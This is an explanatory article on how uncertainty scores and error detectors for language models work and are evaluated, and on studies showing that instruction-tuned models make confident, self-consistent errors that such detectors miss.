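# Confident errors in language models: why uncertainty scores miss them, and how the choice of benchmark changes a detector's apparent quality

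## What is an uncertainty score, and how is an error detector judged?

An uncertainty score is a number attached to a language model's answer, higher when the answer is more likely to be wrong. Most such scores are based on the model's own behaviour, either the probabilities it assigns to the words of the answer or how much its answers agree when it is asked the same question several times. They are mainly used for selective answering, in which a system shows the user the low-scoring answers and withholds the others or hands them to a person. This matters most where mistakes have serious consequences, as in medicine or law. A score that separates wrong answers from right ones is called a detector, as is a classifier trained to do so.

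Detectors that rely on uncertainty scores tend to miss confident errors because these errors can get low scores. A confident error is a wrong answer that the model gives high probability or repeats in sample after sample. It is called a self-consistent error if every sampled answer means the same as the wrong main answer. Confident errors are a problem mainly with instruction-tuned models, which are pretrained models (base models) trained further to follow instructions and hold conversations.

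### Scores from a single answer

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. Given the prompt $x$ and the tokens so far, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A decoding rule then picks one. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token; sampling draws one at random according to the probabilities. The program appends the token to the text and the cycle starts again. Multiplying the token probabilities along the way gives the sequence probability of the whole answer $y$, which is $L$ tokens long:

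$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{l=1}^{L} P(y_l \mid y_{<l}, x)$$

*Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction* (Malinin and Gales, 2020) explains that models work token by token because nobody can build one that directly assigns probabilities to an infinite set of texts of every length, while choosing one token at a time from a finite vocabulary is manageable.

This number measures how likely a text is to follow a prompt, not whether the text is true. If the training text contains more true statements than false ones on some subject, likely statements on that subject will tend to be true, which is why the number is useful at all. But a false sentence can be a very likely continuation, and a true one can be unlikely merely because its wording is unusual. Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025) stress in *CoCoA* that a model may give very different probabilities to two answers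 that mean the same thing, so the probability of one sampled wording is a poor estimate of the probability of its meaning.

A question from *Generating with Confidence* (Lin, Trivedi and Sun, 2023) can serve as an example for all the scores here: "What city was Zeus the patron god of?" Suppose a model answers "Olympia" in three tokens, with made-up probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8. The sequence probability is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.36. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph* (Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues, 2024) subtracts this from one to get an uncertainty score of 0.64. Other studies take the negative logarithm, which gives 1.02. Both scores rank answers in the same order.

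Length does make a difference. Every extra token multiplies the product by a number below one, so long answers look uncertain just for being long. The usual remedy is to average the log-probability over the tokens:

$$\bar{P}(y \mid x) = \exp\left(\frac{1}{L}\log P(y \mid x)\right)$$

For "Olympia" this length-normalised probability is 0.71. Its inverse, 1.41, is the perplexity, a common score that carries the same information. If the model instead answers "Zeus was the patron god of Olympia, Greece", with the same three tokens for the city and eight more at 0.9 each, the sequence probability falls from 0.36 to 0.15. The length-normalised probability rises from 0.71 to 0.84, because the high-probability tokens around the name dilute the effect of the low-probability token in it. The longer answer is therefore more uncertain by the first score and less uncertain by the second, although both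 answers name the same city.

Averaging also gives every token equal weight, regardless of how much it matters to the answer's meaning. Duan, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Shifting Attention to Relevance*, tested whether tokens matter equally, using a base model, OPT-13b, on a set of conversational questions. They deleted each token in turn, measured how much the meaning of the answer changed, and compared this with the token's share of the total uncertainty. Tokens that hardly affected the meaning contributed most of the uncertainty. In their example, the answer is "density of an object", and "of" contributes a disproportionate share of the uncertainty although the meaning depends on "density".

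Token entropy uses more of the model's output. Sequence probability takes in only the probability of the token that the model wrote, while entropy takes in the whole distribution at that position:

$$H_l = -\sum_{v} P(v \mid y_{<l}, x)\,\log P(v \mid y_{<l}, x)$$

Here $v$ runs over the vocabulary, and the score for the answer is the mean of $H_l$ over its tokens. If all the leftover probability at each step of "Olympia" is on one other token, the three entropies are 0.33, 0.69 and 0.50, and their mean is 0.51. If the leftover probability were spread over thousands of tokens, the entropy would be higher but the sequence probability would be the same. Entropy therefore uses more information than sequence probability, but that doesn't reliably make it a better detector. Sequence probability is hard to beat on short outputs, according to Vashurin and colleagues. They criticize many studies for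 leaving it out and comparing new scores only with entropy-based ones that are often weaker.

### Scores from several answers

The alternative is to sample several answers and see whether they agree. This needs only the text, so it works for commercial models whose token probabilities are unavailable. Suppose three samples for the Zeus question are "Olympia", "Zeus was the patron god of Olympia, Greece" and "Corinth". Comparing them word by word takes little computation but does not work very well. The Jaccard similarity, which divides the number of shared words by the number of distinct words in both answers, is only 1/8 for the two answers that name Olympia. Lin and colleagues therefore also use a natural language inference model, a much smaller model trained to judge whether one sentence entails or contradicts another. Two answers count as having the same meaning if entailment is more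 probable than contradiction in both directions. By this rule the three samples contain two meanings, and the number of meanings is itself an uncertainty score.

A smoother version of the score is one minus the average similarity over all pairs of samples, including each sample paired with itself. If the two "Olympia" answers have similarity 1 to each other and "Corinth" has similarity 0 to both, five of the nine entries in the similarity table are 1 and the rest are 0, so the score is 1 − 5/9 = 4/9, or about 0.44.

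Semantic entropy puts the token probabilities back in. It groups the $K$ samples into clusters $C_1, \dots, C_M$ by meaning, adds up the sequence probabilities inside each cluster to get $\hat{P}_m$, and computes an entropy over meanings instead of wordings. The LM-Polygraph version is

$$U_{SE}(x) = -\sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|C_m|}{K}\,\log \hat{P}_m$$

The Olympia cluster has a total probability of 0.36 + 0.15 = 0.51. If "Corinth" has a probability of 0.1, the semantic entropy is 1.21. The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Kang, Bakman and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula that averages over clusters without weighting them by size, and the result for the same three samples is 1.48. If the probabilities are not available, the shares of samples in each cluster (two thirds and one third) can replace them, and the result is 0.64. All three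 scores are called semantic entropy. Unlike a constant difference in scale, a difference in cluster weights can change which of two questions looks more uncertain, so two papers that report "semantic entropy" may have tested different scores.

The grouping step can also go wrong. Duan and colleagues checked entailment judgements by hand for 120 questions with long answers, averaging more than 20 tokens, and found about 36.7% of the judgements undesirable. Semantic entropy is more reliable when answers are a few words long.

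In the counting version, ten samples that all mean the same thing give an entropy of zero, the lowest possible value, whether they are right or wrong. A self-consistent error therefore gets the same score as a fact that the model has learned perfectly. Disagreement among the samples doesn't prove an error either, since some questions have two defensible answers. The distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is meant to capture this.

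The two families also differ in whether the score depends on the particular answer. Sequence probability does, while semantic entropy describes the question as a whole and is therefore the same for all three Zeus answers. Lin and colleagues reserve the word "confidence" for scores that depend on the answer, and report that these more reliably predict whether a given response is correct.

To compute P(True), the program puts the finished answer into a second prompt that asks the same model whether the answer is correct, then reads off the probability of the token "True". The uncertainty score is one minus that probability. The method requires one extra run, and whatever the model has got wrong about the subject carries over into its judgement of the answer. It also seems to need a capable model. In the LM-Polygraph tests, with two base models of 7 and 12 billion parameters, P(True) was in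 most cases no better than random. In earlier work cited by Vashurin and colleagues, it had performed better than sequence probability in models of 70 billion parameters and up.

### Judging a detector by how it orders answers

To test these scores, researchers need to know which answers are wrong. A grader, which can be a rule or another model, compares each answer with a reference and returns either a right-or-wrong verdict or a quality grade. The choice of grader can change a detector's result considerably. Once the answers are graded, two common measures show how well an uncertainty score ranks them.

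AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting half. A value of 1 means every wrong answer scores above every right one, and a value of 0.5 means the score does no better than chance.

For example, suppose three right answers have uncertainty 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, and two wrong answers have 0.05 and 0.9. There are six pairs of a wrong and a right answer. The error at 0.9 is above all three right answers, so its three pairs are in the correct order. The error at 0.05 is below all three, so its three pairs are in the wrong order. Three of the six pairs are correct, which gives an AUROC of 0.5, the value expected from random guessing, even though only one error is confident and the score ranks the other above every right answer. More generally,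 if a share $c$ of the errors is below every right answer and the rest are above every right answer, the AUROC is $1 - c$. If 30% of the errors are confident in this extreme way, an otherwise flawless detector would get 0.7.

A mediocre AUROC can therefore come from a score that is slightly informative everywhere, or from one that is excellent on most errors and worse than chance on a few. AUROC alone doesn't distinguish these cases, but the difference matters to anyone deciding whether to trust low-uncertainty answers.

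AUROC also needs a clean line between right and wrong. For a summary or a translation there usually isn't one, and researchers have to pick a quality threshold, which Vashurin and colleagues call an arbitrary choice that makes results from different papers hard to compare. The prediction-rejection ratio, or PRR, avoids the threshold. Malinin and colleagues introduced it in 2017, for the automatic assessment of spoken language, and it has since become a standard choice; *Why Don't You Know?*, a study of different sources of uncertainty that appeared in 2026, uses it as the primary measure. The procedure is to reject the most uncertain answers step by step and to follow the average quality of those that remain. The result is then set against random rejection and against an oracle, a perfect ordering that always rejects the worst answer first:

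$$\mathrm{PRR} = \frac{AUC_{\text{score}} - AUC_{\text{random}}}{AUC_{\text{oracle}} - AUC_{\text{random}}}$$

Each $AUC$ is the area under a curve of average quality against the share of answers rejected. A PRR of 1 means the score does as well as the oracle, 0 means it does no better than rejecting answers at random, and a negative value means it does worse than random. The curves for the five answers above, with quality 1 for right and 0 for wrong, are as follows.

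| Answers rejected | Quality of the rest, by the score | By perfect ordering | By random rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.60 |

The first rejection helps because it removes the error at 0.9. Each later rejection removes a right answer, until only the confident error is left. *How Reliable are AMR Parser Outputs?* (2026), a paper on programs that turn sentences into graphs of their meaning, gives the formula for the average quality at each step. Taking each area as the plain average of a column gives 0.50 for the score, 0.87 for the oracle and 0.60 for random rejection, so the PRR is −0.36.

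Other studies compute PRR only up to 50% rejection. The CoCoA paper (Vashurin and colleagues) and *ReDAct* (2026), which uses uncertainty scores to decide when an AI agent should defer, both do this because rejecting most of the answers can artificially inflate the quality of the rest. For the five answers, this limit leaves only the first three rows of the table, and the PRR becomes +0.39.

In a third variant, from Malinin and Gales, an oracle such as a human replaces the rejected answers with correct ones, which still count in the average. When answers are graded simply right or wrong, this variant equals 2 × AUROC − 1, so the five answers, whose AUROC is 0.5, have a PRR of exactly 0.

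The swings are much larger with five answers than they would be with thousands, but the direction is general. A confident error is rejected last, and it weighs more heavily as fewer answers remain. A PRR computed over the full range of rejection rates therefore penalizes it heavily, while a PRR that stops at 50% misses much of its effect. Stopping there is defensible, since hardly anyone would run a system that refuses four out of five questions. But PRRs from different papers should not be compared without checking how each was computed.

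AUROC and PRR can also rank detectors differently in practice. Kang and colleagues tested several detectors on GPT-4o-mini's answers to 1,000 trivia questions. One, Self-Detection, measures the agreement between answers to paraphrases of the same question. Another, MARS, weights token probabilities by how much each token contributes to answering the question. Self-Detection had a slightly higher AUROC (0.799 versus 0.792), but MARS had a higher PRR (0.668 versus 0.587). The two detectors may leave different numbers of errors among their most trusted answers, but the published figures aren't enough to confirm this.

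### Calibration and ordering

AUROC and PRR depend only on how the scores rank the answers. Calibration is how closely the confidence values themselves match the actual rate of correct answers. If a model is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Raw uncertainty scores often have to be mapped onto a scale from 0 to 1 before they can be compared this way, since a negative log-probability, for example, has no upper limit. Kang and colleagues call that mapping itself calibration. The LM-Polygraph paper uses the word more strictly, for confidence that reflects the expected quality of the output, and checks this by the mean squared difference between confidence and quality.

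A score can be perfectly calibrated but useless for ranking answers, or the reverse. Suppose a model answers 60% of questions correctly and assigns every answer a confidence of 0.6. Its calibration is perfect, but its AUROC is 0.5 because every right answer ties with every wrong one. Now suppose a model gives five answers, three right with confidence 0.99, 0.98 and 0.97, and two wrong with 0.96 and 0.95. The AUROC is 1 because both wrong answers have lower confidence than all the right ones, but the calibration is poor because average confidence is 97% and only 60% of the answers are right.

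The second fault is much easier to repair. Vashurin and colleagues take a set of answers with known quality and use centred isotonic regression to fit a curve that turns uncertainty into expected quality without reversing the order of any two answers. They also try sorting the answers into bins and using each bin's average quality, but warn that this can change the order unpredictably. Lin and colleagues make the same distinction, treating overconfidence as a separate problem to be fixed by calibration after finding a score that ranks answers informatively.

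An order-preserving correction can lower the confidence of a generally overconfident model, but it cannot move the error at 0.05 above the correct answers at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4. Changing that order would require information that the score does not contain. A model can therefore be well calibrated on average and still make confident errors that such a correction cannot fix.

### The four benchmarks

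TriviaQA consists of trivia questions with short answers, about four tokens long on average. It was designed to test reading comprehension of supplied documents, but uncertainty studies commonly leave the documents out. The task then becomes closed-book question answering, in which the model must rely on what it learned in training. Vashurin and colleagues use this closed-book version, with five solved examples in the prompt. They grade answers with AlignScore, a model that rates how well one text supports another. They check whether the answer supports the reference answer, so that an added explanation doesn't count against it. Duan and colleagues count an answer as correct if its ROUGE-L score, a measure of word overlap with the reference, is above 0.5.

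HotpotQA asks questions that require facts from two Wikipedia articles. To say which of two magazines started first, for example, a model needs both founding dates. The reference answers are short, and the standard graders are exact match and word overlap. The dataset includes the supporting passages, and in one common set-up the model receives them mixed in with eight irrelevant paragraphs. Some studies supply passages, which tests whether the model can read and combine facts, while others give only the question, which tests recall. A detector's score on HotpotQA is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which set-up the study used. The LM-Polygraph benchmark does not include HotpotQA.

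In XSum, the model summarizes a BBC news article in one sentence, with no solved examples in the prompt. By LM-Polygraph's count, the articles average 544 tokens and the reference summaries 30. The quality metrics are ROUGE-L and AlignScore. In the CoCoA paper, AlignScore compares the summary with the article, so a faithful summary can score well even if it looks nothing like the reference.

The WMT datasets come from a yearly machine translation workshop that later became a conference. They consist of single sentences to translate, mostly from the news. A label such as "WMT14" doesn't specify the language pair or the direction of translation. Vashurin and colleagues used French to English from 2014 and German to English from 2019, with outputs of about 33 tokens. They graded the translations with AlignScore and with COMET, a neural model that rates translation quality. Malinin and Gales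 translated from English into French and German and graded with BLEU, which counts short word sequences shared with a reference translation. Very few of their translations reached the top BLEU score, and the rest were spread across the whole range. Because there was no small group of very bad translations to remove, rejecting the worst translations first was not much better at raising the average score than rejecting translations at random.

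## How often are instruction-tuned models confidently wrong?

Estimates vary with the errors a study includes and the threshold it sets for high confidence. The most direct estimate comes from the February 2025 preprint of *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, in which Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues took questions that a model can answer correctly, changed the prompt, and measured the model's certainty when it then answered incorrectly. They found that 10% to 40% of these errors were above the threshold for high certainty, depending on the model, the dataset and the measure of certainty.

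Simhi and colleagues call such errors CHOKE, short for "Certain Hallucinations Overriding Known Evidence". "Hallucination" is the usual word for a factually wrong output. They kept to questions the model can answer because a model that has learned a falsehood from its training text can be expected to be sure of it. Certainty is harder to explain when the same model gives the right answer under a different prompt. In the published version, from November 2025, they describe the change of prompt as seemingly trivial and say it could happen in ordinary use.

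### From a known answer to a confident error

The questions come from TriviaQA and from Natural Questions, a set of queries people typed into Google. The models answer without access to source documents. To find out what a model knows, the researchers put three solved examples before each question and collect six answers of at most five tokens. One is greedy, and the other five are sampled at temperature 0.5, which favours likelier tokens. They count a question as known if the answers consistently match the reference answer word for word.

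The model then answers the known questions again under a new prompt with one solved example. The "Child" prompt is a polite request for help from someone with a big school project and a lot of difficult material. The "Alice-Bob" prompt, which contains deliberate spelling mistakes, describes two students facing a hard test. Alice, the smarter one, asks the questions, Bob answers as best he can, and they need only half the marks to pass. An answer counts as an error if the reference answer does not appear in the first ten tokens of the model's greedy answer.

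Word-for-word matching can mark a correct answer wrong because its wording is unusual, and such an answer would often look like a confident error. The researchers therefore removed answers marked wrong that contained a synonym of the reference, shared more than half of their word stems with it, or differed from it by only a character or two. These and a few similar rules removed between 10% and 45% of the apparent errors, leaving more than 1,000 for most models.

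Simhi and colleagues measure certainty in three ways. The simplest is the probability of the first token of the answer, after skipping filler such as "The answer is". The second is the gap between that probability and the runner-up's. The third is semantic entropy, in the version that gives every cluster of meanings equal weight. For each measure they need a threshold above which an answer counts as certain, and they choose the one that makes the fewest mistakes in separating errors from right answers:

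$$T^* = \arg\min_t \Big( \#\{\text{errors with certainty} > t\} + \#\{\text{right answers with certainty} < t\} \Big)$$

The share of errors that count as certain depends on the mix of right and wrong answers. If 50 of 1,000 answers are wrong, a threshold low enough to count every answer as certain misclassifies only those 50, so the best threshold tends to be low and many errors end up above it. The researchers instead used equal numbers of right and wrong answers, which raises the threshold and makes it harder for an error to count as certain.

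With the Child prompt on TriviaQA, about 20% of the base model Mistral-7B's errors have a first-token probability above 0.5. For the instruction-tuned version, Mistral-Instruct, about 20% of errors have a first-token probability of 0.9 or more. Llama and Gemma models of 8 and 9 billion parameters gave similar results. A cutoff of 0.5 set on the base model would therefore let more errors through if it were kept for the instruction-tuned one. This is a calibration failure, but it doesn't by itself mean that the scores are worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones, because instruction tuning may have raised the probabilities of right answers too.

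$T^*$ is the best available threshold for separating a model's right answers from its wrong ones, so the 10% to 40% of errors above it are the ones a detector using this threshold would miss. Any imperfect detector will miss some errors. The errors above $T^*$ need not have probabilities near 1. At Mistral's threshold of 0.5, an answer counts as certain even if the other possible first tokens are together just as likely.

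### Are certain errors just noise?

If certainty and correctness are only loosely related, some errors will exceed any certainty threshold by chance, and certain errors would not be a special class that needs explaining. To test this, Simhi and colleagues checked whether the same questions produce certain errors under both prompts. They measured the overlap between the two sets of questions by Jaccard similarity and compared it with the overlap in 10,000 random draws of equally many errors.

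When certainty was measured by first-token probability, the overlap was between 18% and 36% across models and datasets, compared with 3% to 13% for random draws. Mistral-Instruct on TriviaQA had the highest overlap, 36% compared with 8% for random draws. With semantic entropy, the overlap was smaller, from 7% to 27%, but still above the random level in every case. If the two sets are the same size, an overlap of 36% means that about half of the certain errors under one prompt recur under the other, and an overlap of 18% means that a little under a third do.

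So the certainty isn't random from one prompt to the next. The test is weaker evidence for the researchers' conclusion that these errors are a distinct kind, because both prompts end in the same question, and almost any stable property of a question would produce some overlap. The errors with the longest answers, for example, would probably recur too. Whatever its cause, the stability is a problem for anyone using a detector, because a fair number of these errors will persist when the prompt is reworded.

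A faulty question or reference answer could also cause an error that persists across prompts. The knowledge test removes many such cases because it requires the model to have produced the reference answer repeatedly. *HACK*, a follow-up by Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), provides further evidence against this explanation by comparing errors across models. Where two models both knew the answers, their errors overlapped by only 9% to 16%. If ambiguous questions were the cause, different models would make errors on the same questions.

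### Weak students, first tokens and small models

The Alice-Bob prompt tells a story about a weaker student in a hard exam, and a likely continuation of that story includes some wrong answers. A model that assigns high probability to a wrong answer might therefore be predicting well what Bob would say. This explanation fits the Child prompt less well, though a childlike voice could conceivably lead the model to give simpler and less accurate answers.

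The follow-up checks this by running the same kind of knowledge test on three base models. It adds ten prompts that explicitly ask for accuracy and ten "realistic" prompts that resemble ordinary requests. Human annotators rated the realistic prompts as neutral. The table gives the share of known questions that each model then got wrong.

| Base model | TriviaQA, realistic | TriviaQA, Alice-Bob | Natural Questions, realistic | Natural Questions, Alice-Bob |
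|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.7% | 4.2% | 7.1% | 9.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.2% | 6.2% | 10.6% | 13.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 4.9% | 6.4% | 9.2% | 12.3% |

The Alice and Bob prompts raise the error rate, but by no more than about three percentage points. On these figures, role-play could explain at most roughly a quarter of the errors. Prompts that asked for truthful answers did no better than the realistic ones. Under one of them, Llama-3.1-8B changed its answer about the national animal of Greenland from the polar bear to the Arctic fox. Simhi and colleagues found in *HACK*, which uses the realistic prompts, that between 9% and 43% of errors on known questions were still made with high certainty. All these prompts include one solved example, while the knowledge test includes three, so some of the errors may be due to the missing examples.

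Measuring certainty from the first token is cruder and can make a model look either less or more certain than it is. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (Yeom, Sok and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the right answer is Saint Basil's Cathedral. The model splits its probability between three accepted beginnings, "Saint" (0.244), "C" (0.131) and "St" (0.115). Together these have more probability than "Mos" (0.312), the start of a wrong answer, but greedy decoding picks "Mos" because it is the most probable single token. In another of the paper's examples, the right answer is Adam Smith and the model writes Adam Levine. A high probability on "Adam" doesn't show how certain the model is about which Adam. Semantic entropy avoids both problems because it is computed from whole answers. Simhi and colleagues also find confident errors with that measure, so the first-token method can't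 be the whole explanation.

Most of the models in these experiments are small. The largest that Simhi and colleagues tested was Gemma-2-27B, which made errors with about the same certainty as the 9-billion-parameter version, and in some cases slightly more. Yeom and colleagues tested 18 Qwen and Llama models with up to 72 billion parameters, half of them instruction-tuned. They examined errors where the model began with a wrong token even though the possible beginnings of the right answer had a combined probability of at least 0.2. In the instruction-tuned Qwen models, the probability of that wrong first token rises from 0.31 at 0.8 billion parameters to 0.57 at 72 billion. In the instruction-tuned Llama models, it rises from 0.33 at 1 billion to 0.49 at 70 billion. In the base models, it stays near 0.30 at every size.

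This agrees with the Mistral comparison and suggests that size adds to confidence in wrong answers mainly when combined with instruction tuning. But the evidence covers only 3% to 10% of the errors that the instruction-tuned models made. It also excludes the most confident errors, because it requires the right answer to have a probability of at least 0.2, which leaves at most 0.8 for the wrong token. And the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model belongs to an older generation than the smaller ones, so the Qwen models differ in more than size.

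### How much of the whole do these errors make up?

The 10% to 40% figure is a share only of errors on questions the model knows the answer to, which are a minority of all errors. *HACK* allows a rough estimate of the size of that minority. It sorts errors by whether the model knows the right answer and whether it is certain of the wrong one. If the model knows the right answer, an error is a "certainty misalignment" when certainty is high, as in CHOKE, and "hesitation" when it is low. If the model doesn't know the right answer, an error is an "uninformed guess" when certainty is high and "informed hedging" when it is low.

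The three base models gave the right answer all six times on about two thirds of TriviaQA questions and failed to give it all six times on about 30%. On Natural Questions, they were right all six times on about a third of questions and failed all six times on more than 60%. Fewer than 6% of questions fell in between, which makes the line between known and unknown less arbitrary than it might seem.

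This is still a test of behaviour, and six correct answers under one prompt may not amount to knowledge. Simhi and colleagues checked the division between known and unknown questions by steering, which means adding a vector to the model's internal activations to push it towards truthful answers. Steering adds no facts, so it should help only where the model already has the right answer in some form. On TriviaQA, it corrected 13% to 21% of errors on known questions and 5% to 7% on unknown ones. The difference is in the expected direction, but most errors on known questions remained. Part of the difference may only reflect that a new prompt had already been enough to change the model's answers to those questions.

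Across all combinations of model and dataset, errors despite knowledge occur on 2.4% to 3.4% of all questions (the share of known questions multiplied by the error rate under realistic prompts). If 9% to 43% of these errors are made with high certainty, certainty misalignment affects between 0.2% and 1.5% of all questions. The models failed to answer 29% to 64% of questions correctly in any of six tries. If even a tenth of those failures were uninformed guesses, they would outnumber the misaligned errors. Simhi and colleagues' first study left high-certainty errors made without knowledge to future work, so the CHOKE figures don't measure how common these are. They are also the errors one would most expect from a model that has absorbed a popular misconception.

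Yeom and colleagues counted the errors in which their instruction-tuned models put at least 0.2 of the probability on a first token that begins a right answer. The share of such errors grows from 16% in the smallest models to 47% in Llama-3.1-70B. The researchers take this as a sign that larger models often have the right answer available when they go wrong. But in about 80% of these cases, the model did start with a right first token and then continued to a wrong answer, as with Adam Levine. Sharing a first token with the right answer is weak evidence of knowing it. The clearer cases, in which the model chose a different first token, are the 3% to 10% already mentioned.

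### Confident by probability, by agreement, or by both

A model can be confident in a wrong answer in one sense and not in another. It may give high probability to each of several different wrong answers, or repeat the same wrong answer every time without giving it much probability. *DECK* (Chauhan, 2026) builds a scheme around this distinction, using only what a detector can observe rather than what the model knows.

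| | Samples disagree | Samples agree |
|---|---|---|
| **High token probability** | Drift: a different wrong answer each time, each with high probability | Entrenched: the same wrong answer each time, with high probability |
| **Low token probability** | Confabulation: a different wrong answer each time, with low probability | Knotted: the same wrong answer each time, with low probability |

All four kinds of error except Confabulation count as confident errors. Of these three, token probabilities can expose only Knotted errors, and comparing samples can expose only Drift. Neither method exposes Entrenched errors. Self-consistent errors, covered in the next section, belong in the column where samples agree.

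Chauhan tested the scheme on Llama-3-8B, GPT-4o and Gemini-2.5-Flash, using 500 questions from each of four datasets. He set the cutoff between high and low to maximise the share of errors flagged minus the share of right answers flagged. This is the same rule as the CHOKE threshold with equal numbers of errors and right answers, so here too "high" is relative to the model and the dataset.

His results give a lower bound on the number of confident errors. He reports how often the best probability score and the best agreement score disagree about an error, which can only happen when the error is in Drift or Knotted. On TriviaQA, they disagreed on 25% of errors for Llama-3-8B, 31% for GPT-4o and 21% for Gemini-2.5-Flash, with margins of 6 to 10 points either way. Across all four datasets, the range was 21% to 42%. At least that many errors were confident by one of the two measures, and Entrenched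 errors add to that total. The remaining 69% to 79% of TriviaQA errors were either Entrenched or Confabulation, but the disagreement rate doesn't show how many were of each type.

Entrenched errors may become more common in stronger models, though the evidence is indirect. On TriviaQA, the best probability and agreement scores had an AUROC of about 0.8 for Llama-3-8B but only 0.65 to 0.68 for GPT-4o and Gemini. Chauhan interprets this drop as a shift towards Entrenched errors. Under his scheme, a separate language model acting as judge should catch such errors if it was trained independently. But the best judge's AUROC also fell, from 0.84 to 0.65 for GPT-4o and 0.63 for Gemini, which gives some reason to doubt his interpretation. The judges may have learned the same errors as the models they assess. Correct answers marked wrong may also make up a larger share of the stronger models' few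 recorded errors.

The clearest case is SelfAware, from which Chauhan took 500 unanswerable questions. The best uncertainty score of each type had an AUROC between 0.48 and 0.59, because the models tended to make up an answer, give it high probability and repeat it. These AUROCs are close to chance, though, so the distinction between high and low confidence means very little on these questions.

### Wrong answers and refusals

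GPT-4o and Gemini-2.5-Flash are well behind the leading models of late 2026. For newer models, there is evidence from factual benchmarks such as SimpleQA and AA-Omniscience, which count wrong answers separately from refusals and so measure how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of declining. These benchmarks do not measure token probability, so their rates of wrong answers are not rates of confident errors in the sense used so far.

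Suppose a model gets 50 of 100 questions right, gets 30 wrong and declines the other 20. Its wrong answers are 30% of all questions, 37.5% of the answers it gave, and 60% of the questions it didn't get right. Any of these could reasonably be called an error rate or hallucination rate, so figures from different sources are comparable only if they share a denominator. Confident errors can make up at most 30% of the questions here, but we can't tell their actual share from the counts, because each wrong answer might have had a probability of 0.3 or of 0.99.

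A model can give a wrong answer while being unsure of it. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that training and evaluation reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. A model that guesses whenever it is unsure will give many wrong answers, but many of these should have low probability or vary between samples, so an uncertainty score can catch them. If developers teach the model to decline when it is unsure, these errors should disappear first. The total number of wrong answers would fall, but the share of confident errors among those left would rise.

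## How much do detectors lose on confident errors?

Detectors that compare samples lose nearly all their value on errors that a model repeats, while other detectors lose part of it. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) separated wrong answers that a model repeats in every sample from those that vary, then tested the same detectors on each group. For Llama-3.1-8B on TriviaQA, the AUROC of semantic entropy fell from 0.9226 on the varying errors to 0.5216, barely above chance, on the repeated ones. The AUROC of average token probability fell from 0.8455 to 0.6243. Much of the drop for semantic entropy follows from sorting the errors by whether the answers vary, so the smaller drops for the other detectors are better evidence of how much detectors lose on confident errors.

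### Sorting errors by agreement

The researchers start with the model's greedy answer. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, compares it with the reference answer and marks it as correct, incorrect or a refusal. The researchers discard the refusals and draw 15 samples at temperature 0.5 for each incorrect answer. A natural language inference model then compares all 16 answers in pairs. If the two answers in every pair entail each other, the greedy answer is a self-consistent error. Otherwise, it is an inconsistent error. In one example, the question is which widely used structural metal is the lightest. The model answers aluminium every time, but the right answer is magnesium.

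This is a strict definition, because one different answer among the 15 samples makes an error inconsistent. If the model gives the same wrong answer with probability $p$ in each sample, the probability that all 15 samples give it is $p^{15}$, which is 46% for $p = 0.95$ and 21% for $p = 0.9$. Many errors in the inconsistent group could therefore be ones that the model repeats nine times out of ten. Tan and colleagues found that the number of self-consistent errors falls steeply over the first few samples and begins to level off after about ten. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024) uses a much looser rule, under which a model is "consistently incorrect" if at least half of its samples give the same wrong answer.

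The low temperature instead makes agreement more likely. Sampling at temperature $T$ raises each token's probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose a one-token answer has probability 0.8 and its only alternative has 0.2. At temperature 0.5, these become 0.94 and 0.06. The chance that all 15 samples repeat the likelier answer is 3.5% at temperature 1 but 40% at temperature 0.5. Simhi and colleagues saw an effect in the same direction in *HACK*, where Mistral models made more high-certainty errors, as measured by semantic entropy, at temperature 0.5 than at 1. A count of self-consistent errors therefore depends on the sampling settings as well as the model.

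### Larger models repeat more of their errors

Tan and colleagues counted both kinds of error on TriviaQA for nine instruction-tuned models. The last column of the table gives self-consistent errors as a share of all errors.

| Model | Self-consistent errors | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1,124 | 23,560 | 5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2,884 | 23,838 | 11% |
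| Llama-3.1-8B | 4,831 | 17,835 | 21% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 3,819 | 8,165 | 32% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 2,303 | 31,076 | 7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6,531 | 27,987 | 19% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 4,837 | 18,475 | 21% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 5,100 | 17,963 | 22% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 4,824 | 11,796 | 29% |

The researchers conclude that self-consistent errors stay stable or become more frequent as models grow, while inconsistent errors become much rarer. This fits the Qwen models from 14 billion parameters up, where the count of self-consistent errors stays near 5,000. In the Llama models, the count more than quadruples between 1 and 8 billion parameters, then falls by about a fifth at 70 billion. The self-consistent share of errors rises at every step in both families. The figure for Qwen2.5-7B is uncertain because another table in the paper gives 4,638 self-consistent errors for it. If the total number of errors is right,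 its self-consistent share would be about 13%.

Part of this rise probably reflects more agreement among a model's answers in general. A very small model seldom gives the same answer 16 times in a row, whether right or wrong, so it has few self-consistent errors even though it is wrong very often. Someone who wants to rely on unanimous answers needs to know instead how many of them are wrong.

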